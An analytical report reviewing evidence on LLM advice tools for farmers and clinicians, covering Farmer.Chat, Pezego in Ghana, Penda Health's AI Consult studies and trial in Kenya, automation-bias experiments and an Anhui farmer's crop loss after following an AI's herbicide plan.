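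Retrieval cannot fill this gap, because the missing facts concern one field in one week and are not in any manual. Suppose a manual recommends 120 kg of urea per hectare for rice, in two equal doses, and a farmer applied the first 60 kg on Tuesday. If she asks how much urea her rice needs, a chatbot that quotes the manual correctly can still answer 120 kg. If she then applies that amount, she will have used 180 kg per hectare in total.

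Weather forecasts and soil maps can supply some of this information, though soil maps give only an estimate for the area, not for one plot. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a WhatsApp chatbot connected to sensors in farmers' fields. In one exchange, it warned a cotton grower that soil moisture had fallen to 30%, with no rain forecast for five days, and told the grower to water by the next evening. But a sensor can't report the last pesticide spray or what the local shop has in stock.

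The chatbot can ask farmers for missing details. Many questions contain few, and one sent to Farmer.Chat read only "coffee spraying". Even among questions from its most active users, an LLM judged only 53% fully clear. In February 2024 Digital Green added follow-up questions that users could tap, and at peak times these made up over 45% of interactions. They help farmers ask for more information, but the chatbot may still need to question the farmer before it can recommend a safe dose.

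### An extension officer in the loop

Pezego, a pest-advice system in Ghana, sends its draft answers to a local extension officer, who can correct them before they reach the farmer. In *Pezego-HITL*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested the software without the officers on 1,240 simulated queries. An answer failed if it broke even one rule, for example by recommending a pesticide that was not registered for the crop.

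| Version, using GPT-5.4 nano | Answers that met every rule |
|---|---|
| LLM alone | 62% |
| With passages retrieved from documents | 71% |
| With searches of a pesticide database | 83% |
| With further LLM checks on each draft | 89% |
| Full system | 94% |

With ordinary retrieval, which most farm chatbots use, 29% of answers broke a rule. This method looks for text similar in meaning to the question, so it can return a passage about spraying maize even if the chemical isn't allowed at that stage of growth. A database search can be limited to products registered for that crop and stage. Operators who rely on approved documents to keep banned or unsuitable pesticides out of answers should probably add such a database.

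The exact percentages are less certain because another LLM, GPT-5.5 Pro, judged whether each answer met the rules. To check this judge, Li and colleagues used 135 reports that officers had reviewed at training workshops. The officers had made substantial changes to 19 reports, and the judge flagged 16 of these, plus two that had not been substantially changed. But many of the changes added local brand names or tips on inspecting the field, which the rules do not require, so agreement with the officers does not show that the judge can recognise an illegal recommendation.

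Sixteen of the 19 corrections concerned the choice or dose of pesticide. Officers gave the local brand names of products and converted doses into amounts per knapsack sprayer, such as 30–40 ml. The software's drafts lacked this local knowledge, which farmers could use when buying and applying pesticide.

Officers have little time for such work, since those in the pilot each supported nearly 1,500 farmers on average. Pezego therefore stores approved answers and reuses them when the crop, pest, growth stage and area match closely enough. It handled 60% of the simulated queries this way. This saves time, but an officer approved the stored answer for a different farm, and it may not suit a farmer who, for example, sprayed last week.

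After workshops and field sessions, the researchers surveyed 30 officers and 36 maize farmers. Farmers said they trusted advice more when an officer had checked it, and most said the Pezego app had saved most of their crop. Nobody measured the harvest or compared it with fields where farmers had not used the app.

### What farmers report and what happens on farms

60 Decibels' *Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) is a larger survey with the same limitation. It interviewed 450 randomly chosen Kenyan users of Farmer.Chat by phone. Of these, 96% said the chatbot had improved their way of farming, 78% reported a "much better" season and 82% found its advice very trustworthy.

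The people in the survey were not typical of the farmers whom voice chatbots are meant to reach. Just over half had a university, polytechnic or similar education, and 28% were women. When the researchers asked which features were most useful, 80% chose text search and 19% chose voice. The survey provides little evidence about farmers who depend on speech recognition. It also had no comparison group, so any improvement that respondents reported in their season could have come from good rain rather than the chatbot.

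60 Decibels compared what farmers said they had done with what the chatbot had advised, a check most surveys leave out. The interviewers could see each farmer's recent questions but not the chatbot's answers, so they could not prompt farmers with its advice.

- 96% of the 450 farmers remembered at least one of their last three questions.
- 66% said that they had acted on the answer.
- 49% described an action that matched the advice fully or partly.

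Only about 110 farmers, or a quarter of the sample, described actions that fully matched the chatbot's advice. One in five of those who said they had acted on the advice had done something it did not contain. One farmer, for example, reported buying pesticides when the chatbot had suggested rearing black soldier flies. Asking users whether they "apply the advice" is therefore unreliable when researchers can't look up what the advice was. Even a complete match doesn't show that the advice was right or that it changed what the farmer did.

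Farmers may also be unable to follow sound advice because they can't afford or find the inputs it requires. In an earlier survey of more than 800 AIEP users, half of those who had not applied the information blamed a lack of money or unavailable inputs. In the Farmer.Chat survey, 19% of the farmers who had not applied any advice in the past month mentioned money and 7% mentioned missing materials, while most said they planned to apply it later.

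A randomised trial in Nakuru County, Kenya, is designed to measure the effects of Farmer.Chat, which these surveys cannot do. According to the AEA RCT Registry, researchers are assigning 600 villages to four equal groups. One group gets Farmer.Chat, one gets a video meant to raise farmers' aspirations, one gets both and one gets neither. The researchers are assigning whole villages because advice spreads between neighbours; 79% of the users 60 Decibels interviewed had shared some in the previous month. Over two seasons, they will compare farmers' knowledge, use of recommended practices, yields and household income across the groups.

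The registry entry, updated in April 2026, contains the design but no results. If yields do not rise, the intermediate measures will help explain why. If knowledge also stays the same, the cause is probably poor answers or low use. If farmers learn the right practice but do not adopt it, the price of fertiliser is a more likely cause than the chatbot.

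## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: three studies of one tool

The Farmer.Chat trial has no published results yet, but researchers have finished a trial of AI Consult, an LLM tool that checks the work of clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya. Two earlier studies examined what those clinicians did with its advice. Penda, a private social enterprise, runs 16 clinics in Nairobi and Kiambu County, where clinical officers see most of the patients. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

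### From a button to automatic alerts

Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. An officer who wanted advice clicked a button in the patient's electronic record and chose what to ask for, such as a long consultation, a one-paragraph summary or a treatment plan. The software sent the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displayed the reply in a text box. Penda had not trained the model on Kenyan patients or given it a library of guidelines to search.

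*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use of AI Consult rose from 4% of visits to 47% in eight months. Officers mostly consulted it about difficult or unclear cases, and often didn't when a case looked familiar. Skipping it saved time, but because officers had to press a button to get advice, the tool couldn't help those who were confident and wrong.

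The second version, launched in January 2025, does not wait for a question. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Whenever the officer finishes a section of the record and moves on, the software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o. The sections are the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. The model's instructions include a summary of relevant guidelines, details of Penda's clinics and sample answers. It returns a reason, a suggested action and one of three colours:

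- Green means no concern, and a tick appears.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, and a bell appears that the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient, and a message pops up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Penda also had to decide how serious a problem should be to trigger a red alert. In early tests, the tool raised red alerts for every gap in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but no officer in a busy clinic could have addressed them all, so Penda rewrote the tool's instructions to be more lenient.

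### Harmful and helpful advice in 1,469 records

Agweyu and colleagues studied the first version in a random sample of visits from July to September 2024. Kenyan doctors from outside the research team compared the officer's notes from before the request, the tool's reply and the final notes.

The doctors judged that 83% of the replies fully dealt with the problems in the notes and that 99% fully or mostly followed local guidelines. Hallucinations appeared in 50 replies (3.4%). The most common kind the doctors could identify was a misread drug name or abbreviation. In one case, the model read "FGC", which officers use for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". An officer can easily catch that mistake because she wrote the abbreviation.

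Harmful recommendations were more common than hallucinations and probably harder to spot, since a reply could follow the guidelines in most respects and still contain one. The doctors found them in 115 replies (7.8%) and considered 37 of these a major safety concern. In 54 replies the problem was an unsuitable medicine, and in 37 the model had left out a critical possible diagnosis.

The officers' notes contained more risks than the replies did. Before the officer asked for advice, 547 of the 1,469 notes (37%) contained a safety concern, and in 137 of those the possible harm was severe or life-threatening. The tool helped reduce the risk in 118 records. The study's abstract describes all 118 as "fully mitigated", but its results section lists 67 as fully and 51 as partly mitigated.

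Officers adopted 25 of the 115 harmful recommendations fully and 42 partly. In absolute numbers, the tool therefore did more good than harm, with 118 records improved and 67 made worse or left with bad advice in them. The rates look much less favourable:

| What happened | Count | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer fully adopted harmful advice | 25 | 115 harmful replies | 22% |
| Officer fully or partly adopted harmful advice | 67 | 115 harmful replies | 58% |
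| Risk fully or partly reduced | 118 | 547 risky notes (from the text) | 22% |
| Risk fully or partly reduced | 118 | 666 risky notes (implied by the table) | 18% |
| Risk fully or partly reduced | 118 | 480 risky notes with helpful advice | 25% |

The paper gives two different totals for risky notes, 547 in the text and 666 in a table. The table's total combines 118 records in which the tool reduced the risk and 548 in which it did not. The 548 seem to include records that were not risky at the start, because they match the sum of three groups mentioned in the text: 420 cases in which officers kept to a risky plan, 115 with harmful advice from the tool and 13 in which officers introduced a new risk unprompted. The better total is therefore probably 547.

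Neither total is ideal, because an officer can't adopt helpful advice that the tool did not give. In 362 of the 420 cases, the tool gave helpful advice and the officer did not act on it. Adding the 118 successes gives 480 cases in which the tool's advice could have reduced a risk, and officers acted on it in about a quarter of them. By any of these counts, they adopted harmful advice more than twice as often as helpful advice.

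Much of the gap may come from inertia rather than from officers being drawn to bad advice. When Agweyu and colleagues reviewed the 37 major concerns again, they found that most were omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. Suppose an officer has prescribed an antibiotic for a viral cold and leaves the prescription unchanged after consulting the tool. If the tool endorsed the prescription, the harmful advice counts as adopted because it matches the final notes. If the tool objected, the helpful advice counts as ignored. Officers made no change in response to the tool in 62% of all records, so inertia could account for a large part of the gap. It is unclear how large, because the second review covered only the major concerns.

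Even where the notes changed, the review can't prove that the tool was responsible. An officer may have already chosen a drug but not typed it when she clicked the button. If the tool then suggested the same drug, the doctors would have credited the tool. There was also no comparison group, and officers may have asked for help with their harder cases, where mistakes are more likely anyway. Experiments that plant errors in the advice avoid this problem, because the researchers decide who sees which error.

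Penda's quality team checked the follow-up records and incident reports of patients whose officers had received harmful advice, and found that the advice had harmed none of them. But a patient who got worse and went to a different clinic might not appear in either source.

Penda's own team had reviewed 100 cases soon after the launch and judged none of the replies unsafe, whereas the outside doctors judged 7.8% harmful. If 7.8% of all replies were harmful, a random sample of 100 would contain none only about once in 3,000 tries, so the outside doctors probably applied a stricter standard. The officers' ratings were no better at detecting harm. Obong’o and colleagues report that officers rated 31% of replies and gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of those.

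The 7.8% applies only to the long form of advice, because the review left out the other forms. In the first eight months, 15% of requests were for the long form and 61% were for the one-paragraph summary. A shorter reply has less room for both bad recommendations and the warnings an officer needs.

### Persuading officers to act on alerts

Penda tested the second version from January to April 2025 in its 15 Nairobi clinics. It gave a random half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. For the others, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A group of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

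In the main part of the study, from March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). These are relative reductions. The error rates behind them, calculated here from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error, are as follows:

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Visits per error avoided |
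|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 11 |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 18 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 14 |

Avoiding one treatment error in every 14 visits is a large benefit for a tool that costs a few cents per patient. But the doctors still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with the tool.

The benefit was much smaller in February, the first month of use. Treatment errors fell by 4%, and the confidence interval ran from a 3% increase to an 11% reduction. Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red alert still unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were resolving hardly any more problems than those who couldn't. Penda reviewed the alerts, found that they were generally sound, and set out to change how clinicians responded:

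- It chose respected clinicians in each clinic to show colleagues how they used the tool and to coach them individually.
- It discussed real cases in training sessions in which a red alert had improved a patient's care.
- It told each clinician their own left-in-red rate and how they ranked against their peers, and publicly recognised those who did well.
- It coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Some had been writing them afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine.

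The left-in-red rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The coaching probably helped, but Penda was also repairing the software at about the same time. In the first weeks the tool had slowed down as more clinicians used it, and red alerts did not always appear. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds. Korom and colleagues see the fall in the left-in-red rate as evidence that active encouragement is essential, but the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the coaching and how much from the repairs.

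The consequences of the early faults may have been serious. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in the first month. The software had raised several red alerts that recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit during which the software, running silently, had also raised red alerts. Reviewers judged that acting on the alerts might have prevented both deaths. Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and the reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had created a new danger.

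Rewarding clinicians for a low left-in-red rate is risky because they can clear an alert without improving care, either by typing whatever removes it or by following a mistaken recommendation. The rate is somewhat related to the quality of treatment. Doctors found a treatment error in 68% of the visits that ended in red for treatment, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green, so even a green rating is weak evidence that the treatment was right. For tests, the error rate did not differ by colour.

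That opinion was uncertain. When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error had a kappa of only 0.22 to 0.29, well below the 0.60 of the graders in the Indian eye survey. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference look smaller, so it doesn't account for the benefit. A more important concern is that the doctors saw only the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters versus 490 by the end of the study, and the treatment category includes advice to the patient and plans for follow-up. A clinician who had always given such advice but never recorded it could lower her measured error rate just by writing it down. OpenAI, which makes the model, also funded the study, employed several of its authors and selected the doctors.

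The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, because of either the extra care or the extra typing. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

### The randomised trial

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues began on 22 April 2025, four days after Penda's study ended. It covered all 16 clinics and used the second version of the tool. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They assigned officers rather than patients because an officer who had seen the tool's advice for one patient would almost certainly remember it when treating the next.

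Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two experienced family doctors judged each possible case, and a third decided if they still disagreed after discussion.

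This trial's funding was more independent. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it. Agweyu and colleagues disclose that OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no part in the trial, and that two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. The odds ratio is the odds of failure with the tool divided by the odds without it, so a value below 1 favours the tool. The raw figures give (102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) = 1.08, which makes the tool look slightly harmful. After adjustment, the tool looks moderately helpful, with an odds ratio of 0.77 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

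### How adjustment reversed the result

The adjusted figure accounts for which clinic and which officer each patient saw. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where most patients were in the AI group, perhaps because people there are sicker, the raw totals make the tool look worse than it is.

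An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 fail (3.0%) | 8 of 200 fail (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 2 of 200 fail (1.0%) | 15 of 1,000 fail (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 32 of 1,200 fail (2.7%) | 23 of 1,200 fail (1.9%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attended Clinic A. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

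Differences between officers can have a similar effect. An officer who sees several hundred patients and treats many of them poorly adds many failures to her group's raw total. The adjusted model, a mixed-effects model, gives each clinic and officer its own baseline, so one busy officer has less influence on the result. The paper gives the number of patients at each clinic but not the number of failures, so it is unclear which of these effects mattered more.

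The adjusted figure is the better one to use because the main analysis has to account for the researchers having randomised officers. A simple count treats the 9,347 patients as if each had been randomised separately. The adjusted result's confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, so it is not evidence that the tool works either. In absolute terms, that is between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients, with a best estimate of 5 fewer.

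Michigan Public reported the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the reduction in the adjusted odds of failure. The AI group had eight more failures, though a listener would probably assume it had fewer.

The estimates for individual clinics favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 separate confirmations, because the model that produced them pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all the clinics. That pull is strong here because a typical clinic had only a dozen or so failures.

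The trial may have hidden a benefit. Officers in the control group had probably used AI Consult before, since the first version had been available across Penda's clinics. In Penda's own study, the share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had it, which suggests that they learned to avoid some mistakes, or at least to avoid the alerts. If officers in the control group had already learned the same things, that would have made the difference between the groups smaller. Penda also audits its clinics regularly, so they may have had less room to improve than clinics elsewhere.

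### A thousand red alerts

A panel of six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 (4.2%) as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The first study found harmful advice in 7.8% of replies, but the two rates don't show whether the tool had become safer, because the panel used a different scale. The panel also looked only at alerts where the model had flagged a serious problem, so it could not find dangers that the model had missed.

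Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged their decision unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%). Since the advice was nearly always sound, officers in most of these cases relied on the tool too little.

Few officers dismissed the alert. Even if all 232 who did were wrong, at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions came from officers who had followed at least some of the advice. For example, an officer might order the test that the tool recommended but keep the antibiotic it flagged. Requiring officers to acknowledge an alert ensures that they see it, but not that they follow all of the advice.

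Some may have had practical reasons that were not in the notes, such as a patient who could not pay for another test. Others may have lost patience with the tool. Clinicians in Penda's 2025 study complained that it turned red when they gave a single dose of a drug in the clinic, or when they prescribed an injection for a patient whose vomiting they had recorded in the notes. Njeri finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and says they are rarely wrong. But even a correct alert takes time to read, and if an officer has ten minutes per patient, a few unhelpful ones can make her less attentive to the next.

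### Better notes without better outcomes

The family doctors also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. These results are statistically strong and agree with Penda's own study, but the trial found no clear benefit for patients.

Part of the explanation may be that notes can improve without care improving. Officers could copy parts of the model's suggestions into the record, and a copied treatment plan may impress a reviewer even if the patient receives the same medicine they would have without the tool. The trial measured some prescribing decisions more directly and found no clear improvement. Among patients with a fever, officers made the right decision about antibiotics for 42% with the tool (61 of 145) and 46% without it (79 of 170). Those groups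 were too small to rule out a real difference in either direction.

One result suggested a change in prescribing. Antibiotics cost an average of $0.15 less per patient in the AI group, which was more than the $0.04 cost of running the model. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the $0.04 excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software. The saving may also have come from officers choosing cheaper antibiotics rather than prescribing fewer.

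Better care does not always change patients' outcomes within two weeks. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with common conditions, including some that clear up by themselves. In the trial, 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, so correct treatment could prevent failure in only a small minority. The benefits of treating high blood pressure or diabetes take years to appear.

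Njeri's best example of a success would also be hard to detect in such a trial. A four-month-old boy came in with a fever and a stuffy nose, which she took for a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, she says, she would have sent him home. If his cold had then cleared up, the 14-day telephone call might well have recorded a successful treatment.

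Some outcome measures can get worse when care improves. In Penda's study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they expected. If the tool leads an officer to withhold a needless antibiotic, the patient may be dissatisfied and go to another clinic, and a researcher who counts further visits would record a worse outcome.

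Better notes can still be useful. A later clinician can use a full record, and a correct diagnosis is worth having even if the patient would have recovered anyway. But an operator can't assume that a 13% drop in treatment errors in the notes will reduce the number of sick patients by the same proportion.

### How many patients it takes to detect rare harm

The trial recorded 14 deaths or hospital admissions in the AI group and 17 in the control group. Independent reviewers found that the tool had caused none of them. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, which is compatible with anything from a 70% reduction in the odds of these events to almost a doubling.

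A standard formula gives the approximate number of patients needed in each group to detect a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The difference between the rates is squared in the bottom line, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients. The trial also had to allow for patients of the same officer having similar results, which the researchers expected to raise the number by half. With that allowance, the formula gives these totals for both groups together:

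| Difference to detect | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1% | About 7,000 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1.5% | About 32,000 |
| Deaths and admissions fall from 0.4% to 0.3% | About 164,000 |

The researchers had planned for the first of these, adding some patients to cover those they might lose. Halving treatment failure was an ambitious target for a tool that only gives advice, and the trial was too small to detect a more realistic improvement reliably. After an early safety review, PATH commissioned two outside academics to estimate how many patients it would take to study serious events as well. The academics' simulations produced an estimate above 100,000, and Bilal Mateen, a senior author on the trial, has put it at about 139,000. PATH and its partners decided not to extend the trial.

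The same calculation applies to harm. If the tool raised the rate of deaths and admissions from 0.3% to 0.4%, it would cause one extra serious event in every 1,000 visits, or about 400 a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. A trial of 9,691 patients would probably be too small to detect that increase.

Penda sees enough patients for a larger study. It had about 41,000 eligible visits by consenting patients during the 11 weeks of its own study, so 100,000 would take a little over six months. Following up that many patients would be harder, because Penda's routine calls reached 39% of patients. The trial's research assistants lost contact with only about 1%, but they kept calling until they got an answer. The researchers would also have to recruit officers from other clinics, because each extra patient of the same officer adds less information than the one before.

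## Wrong advice and users who cannot check it

Officers at Penda's clinics at least partly adopted more than half of the harmful replies they received, but the records cannot show how many would have made the same mistake without the tool. A trial in Pakistan provides clearer evidence because its researchers deliberately introduced the errors.

### Planted errors in six cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. All 44 participants had a medical degree and had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that included practice in judging the models' answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could read a recommendation from GPT-4o or ignore it and use their ordinary references. The recommendations were unaltered for half of the physicians.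 For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored it on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. They also recorded whether the first-choice diagnosis was right.

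| | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a single error, because half of the second group's cases contained none. If that group did as well as the first on its three cases without errors, it must have put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the flawed ones, since 62% and 90.5% average about 76%. On that assumption, each planted error lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 29 percentage points.

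The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone took it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so physicians given partly flawed advice may still have done better than they would have alone.

A 2026 trial of 72 physicians tested whether errors would be easier to notice with cues about the model's accuracy and a traffic-light rating from three other models. Scores rose by 7.6 points, about half of the 14-point drop caused by the planted errors, although the two trials may not be comparable. The ratings help only when the other models do not share the mistake. If they all learned the same error from similar texts, a green light makes the wrong answer more convincing.

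### What written cases leave out

Tests on written cases can show how easily wrong advice misleads physicians, but how often physicians are misled in a clinic also depends on how often the advice is wrong. In the Pakistani trial, the advice was wrong in half of one group's cases, whereas the outside doctors in Kenya found harmful advice in 7.8% of replies. At the Kenyan rate, a loss of 29 points on each flawed case would lower the average across all cases by about 2 points. A modest benefit from the sound advice could outweigh that loss on average, but it would not help the patients who received a wrong diagnosis.

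Rare errors may also be harder to catch, because a physician who encounters a mistake every few weeks has much less reason to become suspicious than one who encounters three in 75 minutes. The loss per error could therefore be larger in a clinic than in the trial.

Other differences make the clinic safer. A physician there, unlike one reading a written case, can examine the patient again, repeat a test or ask a colleague, and may notice the mistake when the patient returns no better. But whoever wrote the case has already selected the relevant facts and put them in order. The physicians in the trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, roughly what a Kenyan clinical officer has for a whole visit, but they spent none of it taking a history or calming a child.

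Planted errors may also be more obvious or more subtle than those the model would make on its own. The trial is good evidence that trained doctors often follow wrong advice, but it gives only a rough idea of how often patients would be harmed as a result.

### Ten scenarios and 1,298 members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested people who, unlike physicians, mostly do not know which findings argue against a diagnosis. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden and very severe headache. The three agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

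The participants were adults in the United Kingdom, and each worked through one or two scenarios as if they had fallen ill at home. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which for most people meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the whole scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

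Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. The chatbots did not significantly correct this tendency.

### Where the conversations failed

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the relevant conditions, which shows where the models' knowledge was lost.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
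| Model named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant listed one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss, about 26 points on average, arose mainly because the models did not get the facts they needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to the model's questions. A doctor would normally ask for these facts, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

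The second loss was larger. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but participants included one in their final answers only about half as often. On average, the models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct, and participants then listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Random choices from the models' suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones.

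Some of the advice was dangerous. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. The model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known from their own conversation that slightly different wording would have changed the answer.

Participants decided what to believe in different ways. One relied on the fact that "the AI seemed pretty confident", which is poor evidence because an LLM can state a mistake as fluently as a fact. Another held back some information and used it later to test the model's suggestions. This is a real check that needs no medical training, but few people are likely to think of it while ill.

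The usual laboratory tests would not have predicted these results. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions while its users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients. The simulated patients identified relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, and their results in each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. This is also a reason for caution about farm chatbots, since the Pezego team in Ghana measured its software's accuracy on simulated queries.

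The experiment is limited because participants received £2.25 each to imagine an illness, while someone with a real headache knows more about it and cares more about the answer. The models also date from 2024, and companies have since released much stronger ones. A model that questions the user before answering could prevent much of the first loss. The second loss will probably persist unless the model also helps the user choose between its suggestions.

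Comparable evidence from poorer countries is scarce. The Chinese trial of a chatbot session before a consultation was larger, but it measured health awareness, not whether people could recognise an emergency. The British results could overestimate how well chatbots would work for a village clinic's patients, who may have less schooling and may have to use error-prone speech recognition. But the British control group had good internet access and could read medical websites in its own language. Where people lack such access, a chatbot that does no better than an internet search may still be an improvement, so the results could also underestimate the benefit.

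### A sesame field in Anhui

In July 2026, a 67-year-old farmer named Wu in Chuzhou, in the Chinese province of Anhui, lost about ten hectares (25 acres) of sesame after spraying a mixture that a general-purpose AI assistant had recommended. The news portal 凤凰网安徽 reprinted a detailed Chinese account from Litchi News, *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026).

Wu had started using the app more than a year earlier, asking it when to spray and fertilise. He doubted the answers at first, but they proved useful and he gradually came to follow them completely. On 10 July, according to Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds*, he asked about weeds in his rice and then about killing the weeds and insects in his sesame together. He added that he wanted to spray from a drone. The app produced a full plan with two herbicides and two insecticides. The day after he sprayed, the sesame was dying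 faster than the weeds.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops*, which relied on a machine translation of a Taiwanese article, mistranslates the names of the herbicides as "flupyrimethalin" and "flusulfasulfaether", which are not real chemicals. The Chinese names refer to haloxyfop-P-methyl and fomesafen.

Haloxyfop kills grasses and spares most broadleaf crops, so that part of the plan was reasonable. Fomesafen kills broadleaf plants, including sesame. It is used mainly on soybeans, which tolerate it. A pesticide shop near Wu's farm told the reporter that farmers must not spray it on sesame. A technician said it can be used on some other crops, but only if the farmer aims it at the weeds instead of spraying the whole field, as a drone does.

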